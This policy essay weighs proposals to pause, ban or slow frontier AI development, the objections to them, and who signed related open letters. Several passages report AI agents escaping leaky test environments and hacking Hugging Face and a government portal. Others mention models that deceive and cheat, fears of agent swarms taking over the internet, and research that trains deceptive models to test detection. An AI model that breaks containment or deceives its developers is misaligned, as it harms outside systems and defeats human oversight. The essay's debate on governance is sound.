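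The first two proposals depend on tests that reveal danger early. Such tests can work for abilities that grow gradually. If models can complete a quarter of the steps in a cyberattack this year and half of them next year, regulators can act before any model completes them all. Early detection is much harder for abilities that appear suddenly or that a model conceals. The Venice scientists wanted safety cases as well because they recognised that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model.

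Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn anything from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying, so extra time would now be useful. If he is right, the best time to slow down is after models start to misbehave but before they can do catastrophic damage.

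The summer's incidents suggest there is such a period, since the models caused little economic damage and hurt nobody. But it may be short. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, which would put the danger between March and September 2027. This is one executive's worry and not a measured forecast, but anyone who shares it cannot expect to negotiate a treaty before choosing the trigger.

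A fixed waiting period applies to every big gain in capability, whether or not anyone has found a danger, so it doesn't depend on prediction. But it can't delay progress by much. If a company takes six months to produce each generation of models, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. Anthropic's 14 days would slow it by about 7%. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but even the longer waits would take at least four generations to add up to one year. A company could also avoid the rule by releasing several small improvements instead of one large one, unless the law counted them together.

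### Whether preparing delays action

Supporters of a ban worry that governments will use up the available time on preparation. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI policy and a legislative proposal for testing frontier models. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, replied that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. On that view, testing models before release is too late. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection because they would let regulators block training and internal use as well, but only in countries that passed such laws.

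Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays in the lead pushes its rivals to go faster. Anthropic argues that a leading company can also pull others towards better safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". A company that promotes slowdown tools while racing to build the next model may therefore speed up AI more than it slows it down.

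The proponents' best reply is that every serious limit needs the same tools. A government that banned large training runs would still need registers, audits and inspectors to find violators. The complaint that nobody can check Anthropic's delay is therefore an argument for building these tools. Scholefield and colleagues add that countries could start some of the work now, without a treaty or new science, by requiring security audits, making cloud companies identify their large customers, and collecting incident reports. They recognise that people may respond only to evidence of actual harm, and expect the incident reports to build support for stronger measures.

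Amodei likewise wants companies to agree on standards while legislatures are still working on laws. He does not think these standards can replace regulation, because a single company that ignores them could endanger everyone.

The history of arms control is also an argument for patient groundwork. Noema compared the IDAIS meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. The conferences helped bring about several arms control treaties, but the first, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years after the first conference, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later.

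Some of the time for preparation has already passed. The Venice scientists called for tripwires, contingency plans and verification research in September 2024. Nearly two years later, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. Even a modest request can take a long time to meet. This doesn't prove that asking for preparation delayed a ban, because governments didn't adopt the bans that other campaigners proposed either.

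Preparation is most likely to delay action when states have not committed in advance to act. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would already have agreed to pause a model before anyone knew whose model it would be. Under *Pacing the Frontier*, governments might have the tools ready but would still have to decide whether to use them, probably against the wishes of whichever country or company was ahead.

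## The case against international bans and limits

People who sign these proposals believe that international limits on AI, or at least the means to impose them, would make the world safer. Their opponents differ in their reasons and in what they oppose. The White House rejects global governance of AI in any form. Dean Ball, who debated Max Tegmark about superintelligence, opposes a ban but had little objection to a narrow test for models that might take over the world. A successful argument against a ban may therefore do little to weaken the case for a containment standard or a register of incidents.

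### An engineering problem

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about the incidents of 2026, including the one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in an interview for Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He called the test environments "leaky and horribly designed", said many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity, and described such failures as "totally preventable". The journalist Eoin Higgins likewise concluded in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly and that they had followed a logical route to an outside server.

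LeCun made his wider argument in Seoul in October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Because AI improves gradually in many fields, he argued, no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

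Supporters of limits can accept most of this account and still worry. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. If they did it to complete their assigned task, they reached a goal by means their developer did not want, which is the kind of failure supporters fear. A better test environment would have held these agents, but it might not hold one that finds software flaws faster than its builders can. LeCun's two exceptions also matter, because an AI that is good at software has the main skill it needs to break into computers or help build its successor.

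LeCun's comparison with jets supports regulation, so his argument is mainly against stopping development. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and countries coordinate their aviation standards through a UN agency. If AI improves gradually, as jets did, early-warning thresholds should work well.

### The American lead

The Trump administration bases its case on rivalry with China. In September 2026 the president told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that whoever wins at AI wins overall, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. His administration now calls all AI "superintelligence" or "SI", a broader meaning than the word has in the proposed bans. Four days later he said that people who want brakes on AI want to "stop our progress". He also rejected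 joint work with China, and *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

US officials give two further reasons to oppose international limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government also complained that Chinese companies had tried to use international efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) links this complaint to a fear that rivals will write the rules in any global body.

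This argument is strongest against an agreement that slows only the leader, or one that a rival can break in secret. A pause that both countries followed would preserve the American lead. MIRI's ceiling on training would gradually shrink that lead, because it would hold new models in both countries to the same level, far below today's best.

Bessent is right that a country with the best models can find and repair weaknesses in its own software first. The London scientists' plan would keep that advantage by giving verified defenders early access. But Bessent was wrong to claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) noted that OpenAI's agents had hacked several websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. Staying ahead of China therefore does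 not protect anyone from a failure in an American laboratory.

The administration's position also depends on the danger being small. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Being the first to build a superintelligence would be much less attractive if he thought an American company might lose control of it.

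### The benefits a ban would cost

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios warned against treating AI the way governments treated nuclear power, which he called a foundation for abundance, "abandoned and left unrealized". He said a focus on speculative risks also protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The nuclear example shows that caution can do harm, since countries that closed reactors early often burned more coal and gas instead, and the air pollution killed people.

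A temporary pause might also last much longer than planned. In the post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most recent progress and depends on momentum, so investors who left would be hard to bring back. AI would then improve only as fast as computer chips did. To wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

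Katja Grace disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), calling the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She also doubts that a halt would last forever, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again.

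People who agree about the value of new medicines can reach opposite conclusions about an AI ban because they estimate the risk of extinction so differently. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, or 600,000 a year, and a ban would delay this but remove all risk of extinction. Ball put the chance of a deadly AI takeover at about 0.01%. Even if such a takeover killed all 8 billion people, the expected deaths would be 800,000, so a delay of more than about 16 months would lead to more deaths than the ban prevented. With a 10% risk, the expected deaths would be 800 million, and the delay would have to last more than 1,300 years. The calculation ignores future generations and everything AI might do besides saving lives.

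In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to keep the benefits people already get from AI during a pause. New AI chips would be replaced with "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-authored the proposal, suggested in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last ten years. People could keep using existing models during that time, but they would have to wait for any cure that needed a better one.

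### Laws that already exist

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, has said that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, although in August 2026 she called the loss of human control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). She argues that the Act already requires developers to keep assessing risks and maintain safety mechanisms, and that companies from elsewhere take EU rules into account because they want to sell in Europe.

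The Commission has begun to use these powers. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that it had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and firms in China, and told them how to carry out an outside evaluation. It can also fine developers a share of their worldwide turnover. No international AI body has comparable powers, so for now the Act restrains developers more than any of the treaty drafts do.

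But for people who want a ban, the Act has large gaps. It largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training and testing their models. It doesn't apply to military systems. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models normally begin at 10^25 operations of training compute, ten times the level at which MIRI's agreement would make training illegal. A company that never sold in Europe could ignore the Act.

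Virkkunen wants international cooperation, and she expects countries that now refuse to regulate AI to change their minds quickly because of the risk of very serious incidents. Her argument against waiting for a treaty is compatible with having one later. The American argument goes further. Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US government had clarified how existing law enforcement tools apply to harmful uses of AI. Like lawsuits, those tools mostly work after someone has done harm.

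### Who would control the power to stop AI

To stop AI development everywhere, an authority would need to inspect data centres in every country and force their owners to comply. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that centralised control in the name of safety increases the risk that someone will use AI tyrannically.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a more careful case in "The Totalitarian Threat" in 2008, before anyone proposed these treaties. He argued that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable partly because their people could see a better life in freer neighbouring countries. A world government would have no neighbours, so if it became totalitarian it might last a very long time. He also feared that people would accept such a government to protect themselves from some other catastrophe. An AI agency is far from being a world government, but Caplan's argument would apply if the agency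 gained the power to use force and nobody outside could resist it.

Supporters of a ban reply that it need not be intrusive if it comes soon, while leading models still need huge numbers of specialised chips. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that in ten years, better chips and methods might allow serious AI development on a laptop. People who fear surveillance therefore have reason to prefer an early ban to a late one. This argument is reasonable for limits on chips but much weaker for MIRI's restrictions on research, which would affect teaching and publishing from the start.

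The agency's design could also concentrate power. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China could each block the other's use of the technical body. But together they could hold a joint monopoly, deciding which models everyone else may train under rules other countries could not change. Holliday noted that manufacturers could set inference-only chips to run only approved models, which could create a similar problem by giving control to whoever approves the models.

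American officials also apply this objection to much milder proposals. Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered that the UN's plans were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with individual countries, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Gill was right about those plans, which involve discussion and scientific advice, but his answer would not reassure anyone worried about a treaty that required foreign inspectors to approve training runs.

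According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Ball also fears that early regulation could lock in a focus on the wrong problem, along with the wrong tools and institutions. For example, it might rely on compute thresholds for models when governments ought to regulate companies, or set up a body that the AI industry later captures. Ball opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025, after new models had impressed him. A state legislature can revise its laws more easily than many governments can renegotiate a treaty.

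Power might become concentrated even without a treaty. If President Trump is right that whoever wins at AI wins overall, an unrestricted race would also end with one country or company in control of everyone else. Critics therefore have to show that an international agency would be more dangerous than the winner of the race, which is much harder than showing that it would be dangerous.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

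Other critics think only the threat of force can restrain a rival. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a moratorium would fail. They said armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

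"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. Because every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt. The paper argued that the great powers were already in roughly this position, since data centres are large and hard to defend.

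Two criticisms seem especially serious. "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage", a 2025 paper from the US policy institute RAND, argues that comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. If China bombed a data centre in Texas because it suspected a dangerous training run, the United States would probably treat the strike as an act of war.

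The other criticism, made by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in his 2025 article "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem", is that a rival's AI progress can be hard to observe. A state can count a rival's chips and watch its power lines, but may miss a breakthrough in algorithms. It might therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. States could reduce both risks by agreeing which projects would provoke a response and allowing inspections, but this would mean negotiating much of a treaty.

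Deterrence may still help enforce an agreement. If it replaces an agreement, it relies on states to judge correctly, in secret and probably in a hurry, how close a rival has come to superintelligence. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems less confident about the outcome than a believer in stable deterrence would be. He wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

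Some critics would rely on alliances instead. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that American protection persuaded more allies to do without them than the treaty did. However, of those four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, then cheated and left. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Nine have it today, though nobody can say exactly how much the treaty helped.

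### Safety research on frontier models

A halt to frontier development might also slow work on making AI safe. Anthropic argued in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need such systems to study them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separates three things safe development needs: progress on safety, ways to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. In those terms, the objection is that too much restraint would harm the other two.

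The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Even Amodei, who opposes a general pause, thinks today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. Researchers could keep studying them during a pause, and many more people might join in. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause by a single company in which staff move from capability research to alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and to products. An international pause could free researchers in the same way at every company at once.

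The rules would have to leave room for safety experiments. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive people, then test whether they can detect the deception. A limit on post-training could prevent this with the largest models, and chips that can only run models, not train them, would make it impractical unless laboratories kept some older hardware. The harm to this research would also grow the longer a pause lasted. During a one-year pause, researchers would still have plenty to learn from existing models. After twenty years, they might have learned most of what they could from those models and still not know whether their methods worked on stronger ones.

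### Which proposals each objection reaches

Two of the objections, the claim that existing law is enough and the American rejection of global governance, apply to almost any binding agreement. The others mainly concern bans and caps.

| Objection | Bans and compute caps | Red lines | Oversight bodies and slowdown tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is an engineering problem | Strong | Weak where the ability already exists, as with cyberattacks | Weak, since engineers also need standards |
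| The leader would lose its advantage | Strong if the cap is below current models | Strong only for abilities that armed forces want | Weak until somebody uses the tools |
| People would lose large benefits | Strong | Depends on the standard of proof | Weak |
| Existing law is enough | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The agency would have too much power | Strong | Depends on who licenses models | Strong only if the body can order a halt |
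| Deterrence is more realistic | Strong | Moderate | Weak, since deterrence also needs monitoring |
| Safety research would suffer | Strong for long bans | Weak | Weak for short pauses |

This helps explain why some opponents of global rules accept narrower cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but saw potential benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Trump said after his November summit with Xi Jinping that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Bessent saw no conflict between the AI race and the two leaders' understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions.

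The US and Chinese governments also favour some notification of serious incidents. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, calls for an early-warning system instead of the telephone line between senior officials that they have discussed. AI models spread among companies and users everywhere, more like a disease than like nuclear weapons, which a few states hold in known places. An early-warning system would place few demands on a country that wants to stay ahead, although companies would still have to admit their failures.

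### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument depends on how near the danger is. LeCun sees no prospect of AI taking over. Amodei feared in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If LeCun is right, banning only superintelligence would do little harm for now, but a low compute cap would block useful models without reducing any risk of a takeover. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late if Amodei is right, so governments would need national laws or a quick deal between the main powers.

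People also disagree about whether rivals would cheat. Tegmark's argument about the two races implies that this depends largely on whether a government thinks it could control a superintelligence. Chinese diplomats support a central role for the UN, but their public statements cannot show whether China's leaders think they could control one. It is also unclear whether American leaders think they could.

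A large training run would be easier to detect than a new algorithm, because it takes chips and electricity that inspectors can look for, while the algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes. The US government opposes global rules but is hopeful about inspection technology. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), it told a UN committee that AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements". Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation as a rival got closer to building a dangerous system. If the rival were ten years away, they could miss a violation for months and still stop it, but if it were one training run away, they might have only weeks.

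## Who signed, who declined, and what a signature shows

Campaigners like to point to their eminent supporters, who include some of the most respected people in AI. But the total numbers of signatories are hard to compare, and a longer list doesn't mean that more experts agree. Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, many of them members of the public. All the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for AI companies, and the scientists at an IDAIS meeting sign a text they have just written together.

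### How many people signed

A dash in the table stands for an unknown number.

| Document | At launch | Latest dated count | AI researchers | AI company staff | Signatories in China | How organisers check names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call | Over 200 people, over 70 organisations (September 2025) | Over 300 people, over 90 organisations (July 2026) | At least four Turing Award winners | Some, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google staff | At least four people and four organisations | They review each submission and confirm it by email |
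| Statement on Superintelligence | Over 15,000 on the first day (October 2025) | 71,390 (July 2026) | – | – | – | Email checks, spam and duplicate filters, staff review |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 (28 July 2026) | 1,324 (2 August 2026) | Many, alongside recruiters and sales staff | All | No Chinese company among the main employers | Not stated |
| October 2026 letter | Between 200 and about 400 (13 October 2026) | 499 (19 October 2026) | Most are AI or cybersecurity researchers | – | – | Not stated |
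| IDAIS-London | – (April 2026) | – | Most | – | At least two | Participants sign at the meeting |

The organisers of the Global Call deliberately keep its list of signatories short, inviting only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reported that over 200 people had signed at the launch, and the campaign claimed more than 300 by July 2026. Four of the signatory organisations are Chinese, including the model developer Z.ai.

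The campaign also counts 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award among the Global Call's signatories. Only five of them won for work on computing or neural networks: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Joseph Sifakis and John Hopfield. Three others are linked to the Peace Prize through institutions that won it. Ahmet Üzümcü accepted it for the chemical weapons inspectorate he led, and two climate scientists held posts in the UN climate panel that shared it in 2007. Üzümcü's extensive knowledge of enforcing a weapons ban is relevant, but most of the 15 have no special knowledge of what AI systems can do.

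The Statement on Superintelligence gained most of its signatures quickly. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 on the first day, and Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* counted over 850 public figures among the early signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz saw 32,214 names when he wrote about it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000. By the end of October 2025 there were almost 65,000, about nine-tenths of the 71,390 that the Statement's website showed in July 2026. That total includes 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

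In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed a much larger number beside the Statement, 134,015. Growth can't explain the difference, because the count of 71,390 is more recent. The institute may have counted submissions that later failed its checks, or added names from other campaigns, but it doesn't explain the difference in either place. The list also dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its launch, so it may contain other mistakes. The safer figure is 71,390, which fits the earlier counts.

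In March 2023, forged signatures, including one in Xi Jinping's name, appeared on the institute's pause letter. The institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each name before publishing it. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. These checks mainly establish that a signatory is real, not how much that person knows about AI.

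Signature counts for *Pacing the Frontier* differ because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the day of publication. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. The total later reached 1,386.

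The number of signatures on the October letter also rose. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* mentioned more than 200 researchers on 13 October, while a Reuters story that day, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), reported about twice as many. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) listed 406 names the next day. The figure of 463 from dpa-AFX is probably from a little later. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI* (2026) reported 499 by 19 October, and Infobae (2026) still wrote "almost 500" on 24 October.

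Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang but does not give the total number of signatories. The group was small enough to draft the statement together over three days. People who help draft a statement know what they are agreeing to, so each of these signatures is probably stronger evidence of informed support than a name on a web form.

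### The same names on several lists

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the Global Call, the Statement on Superintelligence and the October letter. Yao also signed the Global Call. Bengio and Russell signed the IDAIS statement in London, and Fortune (2024) reported that Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed the one in Venice in 2024. Adding up the lists would count these people more than once and exaggerate the size of the movement, especially among its best-known scientists.

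Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, signed both the Global Call and *Pacing the Frontier*. So did Dawn Song, who appears as a Berkeley professor on the first list and as a vice-president for AI research at Meta on the second. All three help to build the systems they want governments to restrain.

Dean Ball attacked the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025, but by July 2026 he was working at OpenAI and had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He explained that he still didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for how to do it "would be negligent". His signature doesn't show that he had changed his mind about superintelligence, because he could accept preparing for a slowdown without accepting a ban.

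The heads of the leading companies have been more selective. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which asked for no specific measure, but none of them signed the Global Call. Max Tegmark (2025) wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had personally offered the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies the chance to sign the Statement on Superintelligence and that "none chose to do so".

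Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman and Hassabis are not among the leading names on the list, though both have spoken in favour of being able to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and Axios reported that, the day after it was published, Altman discussed the "need" to slow AI.

Competition alone does not explain why these leaders declined to sign. A chief executive who wanted to stop short of superintelligence, but feared that rivals would carry on, should welcome a ban that applied to everyone. The refusals suggest that these leaders either did not want such a ban or objected to its wording. They have said that AI is dangerous, and Amodei has said that governments should prepare to slow it down, but they have not endorsed a prohibition on what their companies are trying to build.

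### Who signed inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* is the only one of these documents whose number of signatories can be compared with the size of a known workforce. A copy of its list saved on launch day shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which together make up 98% of the names. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

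Andrew Trask, whose estimates appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), compared the totals that evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The percentages are rough. Some Google signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower. The figures also include people who do not develop AI, among them a recruiter and a government sales executive at Anthropic.

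More than nine in ten employees at each company had not signed, but that is weak evidence of opposition. Some would not have heard about the statement in time, and others avoid petitions. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, who signed at a much higher rate. The share of employees who signed at each company is best read as a minimum level of support for a modest request.

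Employers may also have influenced who signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so their employees had little reason to fear signing it, and some may have felt encouraged to. At Meta, by contrast, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed in the same week that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". A senior employee's signature therefore doesn't commit the company, and the organisers present all comments on the statement as personal views.

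### Why people signed

Many signatories gave reasons from their own work. Song said agents could already exploit real software flaws, citing ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn 898 such flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face that July. Another signatory, Matthew Rahtz of Google, had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still called the recent pace of progress "a shock".

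Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, supported the October letter for more practical reasons. He thought companies could have prevented some of the breaches by isolating their test environments and giving the systems fewer permissions. He also thought an international register of failures would help mainly by spreading lessons, as aviation investigators do after a crash, without forcing every country to regulate AI the same way. Ron Rivest of MIT and the privacy researcher Carmela Troncoso also signed. Both specialize in computer security, the field best placed to judge how models should be contained.

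Signatories of the same text can want different things. In Hardin's press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, Bengio described what scientists must find out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligence "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that might "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Bengio might one day support building superintelligence if scientists learned to do it safely, but Moore sounds as if he never would.

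The views of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* vary just as widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". An OpenAI colleague who posts as @viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping," and promised to fight any permanent pause. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considered it obvious that the option should exist. A government would be wrong to count all three as supporters of a slowdown.

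### Why others refused

One person who appeared to work at OpenAI told Tegmark he would not sign the Statement on Superintelligence because it was "vague, hard to operationalize". He saw no agreed way to separate work on superintelligence from work on AI in general, and feared that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret. Another commenter had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and accepted the new statement's condition of scientific consensus, but not its condition of public buy-in. He argued that the public often opposes good policies, and that free speech and free markets, for example, survive because leaders defended them.

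These people had reasons for refusing other than a belief that AI was harmless, as did some who disliked the campaign's tone. One commenter suggested that the slogan "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", used in an email to signatories, would put off undecided employees of large technology companies.

Yann LeCun, who blames the recent incidents on poor engineering, did not sign the October letter. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, did sign it, so readers can't decide whom to believe by prizes alone.

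Fear kept some people off the lists too. Tegmark said an employee of a leading company had told him he would sign the Statement if it weren't for the effect on his career. The apparent OpenAI employee thought such fears were mistaken, and said that as far as he knew, colleagues who had backed a Californian AI safety bill had suffered no harm. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. Their employers mostly welcomed that request, so it is plausible that others kept quiet about supporting a ban.

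Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* questioned the signatories' motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected established companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Sinofsky's point applies to chief executives, who can at least slow their own laboratories, but most signatories have no such power. A researcher who calls for limits on her own field also risks some of her future work and income.

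### What a list can't prove

People choose whether to sign, so a list shows that support exists but not how common it is. Organisers can also gain names by weakening the text. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers would take "emerging risks" in *Pacing the Frontier* to mean today's hacking incidents, while many signatories were thinking of the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible "on purpose" and thought this was the right decision. The ambiguity probably attracted more senior people, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence of what they believe.

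A signatory may also want more than the text asks for. Soares signed the Statement on Superintelligence even though he would have written it differently, because he did not want small disagreements to divide people who opposed the race.

### What researchers tell surveys

Surveys measure opinion better than signatures do because researchers choose whom to ask, including people who would never sign a letter. The largest survey on this subject is "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

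Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. That assumption removes the fear that rivals will race ahead.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
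| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted AI to speed up than to slow down. But about 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Evidently, many researchers who see a serious risk still do not want a general slowdown.

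Two other surveys asked about regulation and institutions. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two major machine-learning conferences and received 524 replies, a 17% response rate. Respondents strongly trusted international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and had little trust in armed forces to do so. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 US-based AI experts whether they worried more that their government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 56% chose "not far enough". Pew found them mainly through AI conferences and did not claim they represented all experts.

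The low response rates may have skewed the results toward people with strong views. The surveys also predate the breaches of 2026, which may have changed many minds, and none asked about a treaty, red lines or a ban on superintelligence. A researcher could want faster progress in medicine and still oppose building a system that outperforms everyone at everything. But the results don't support Tegmark's claim, in the press release for the Statement, that "experts want to ban" superintelligence. Some very eminent experts do, but nobody has shown that most do, and the survey on speed suggests that a broader halt would divide the field.

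### Making private opinions public

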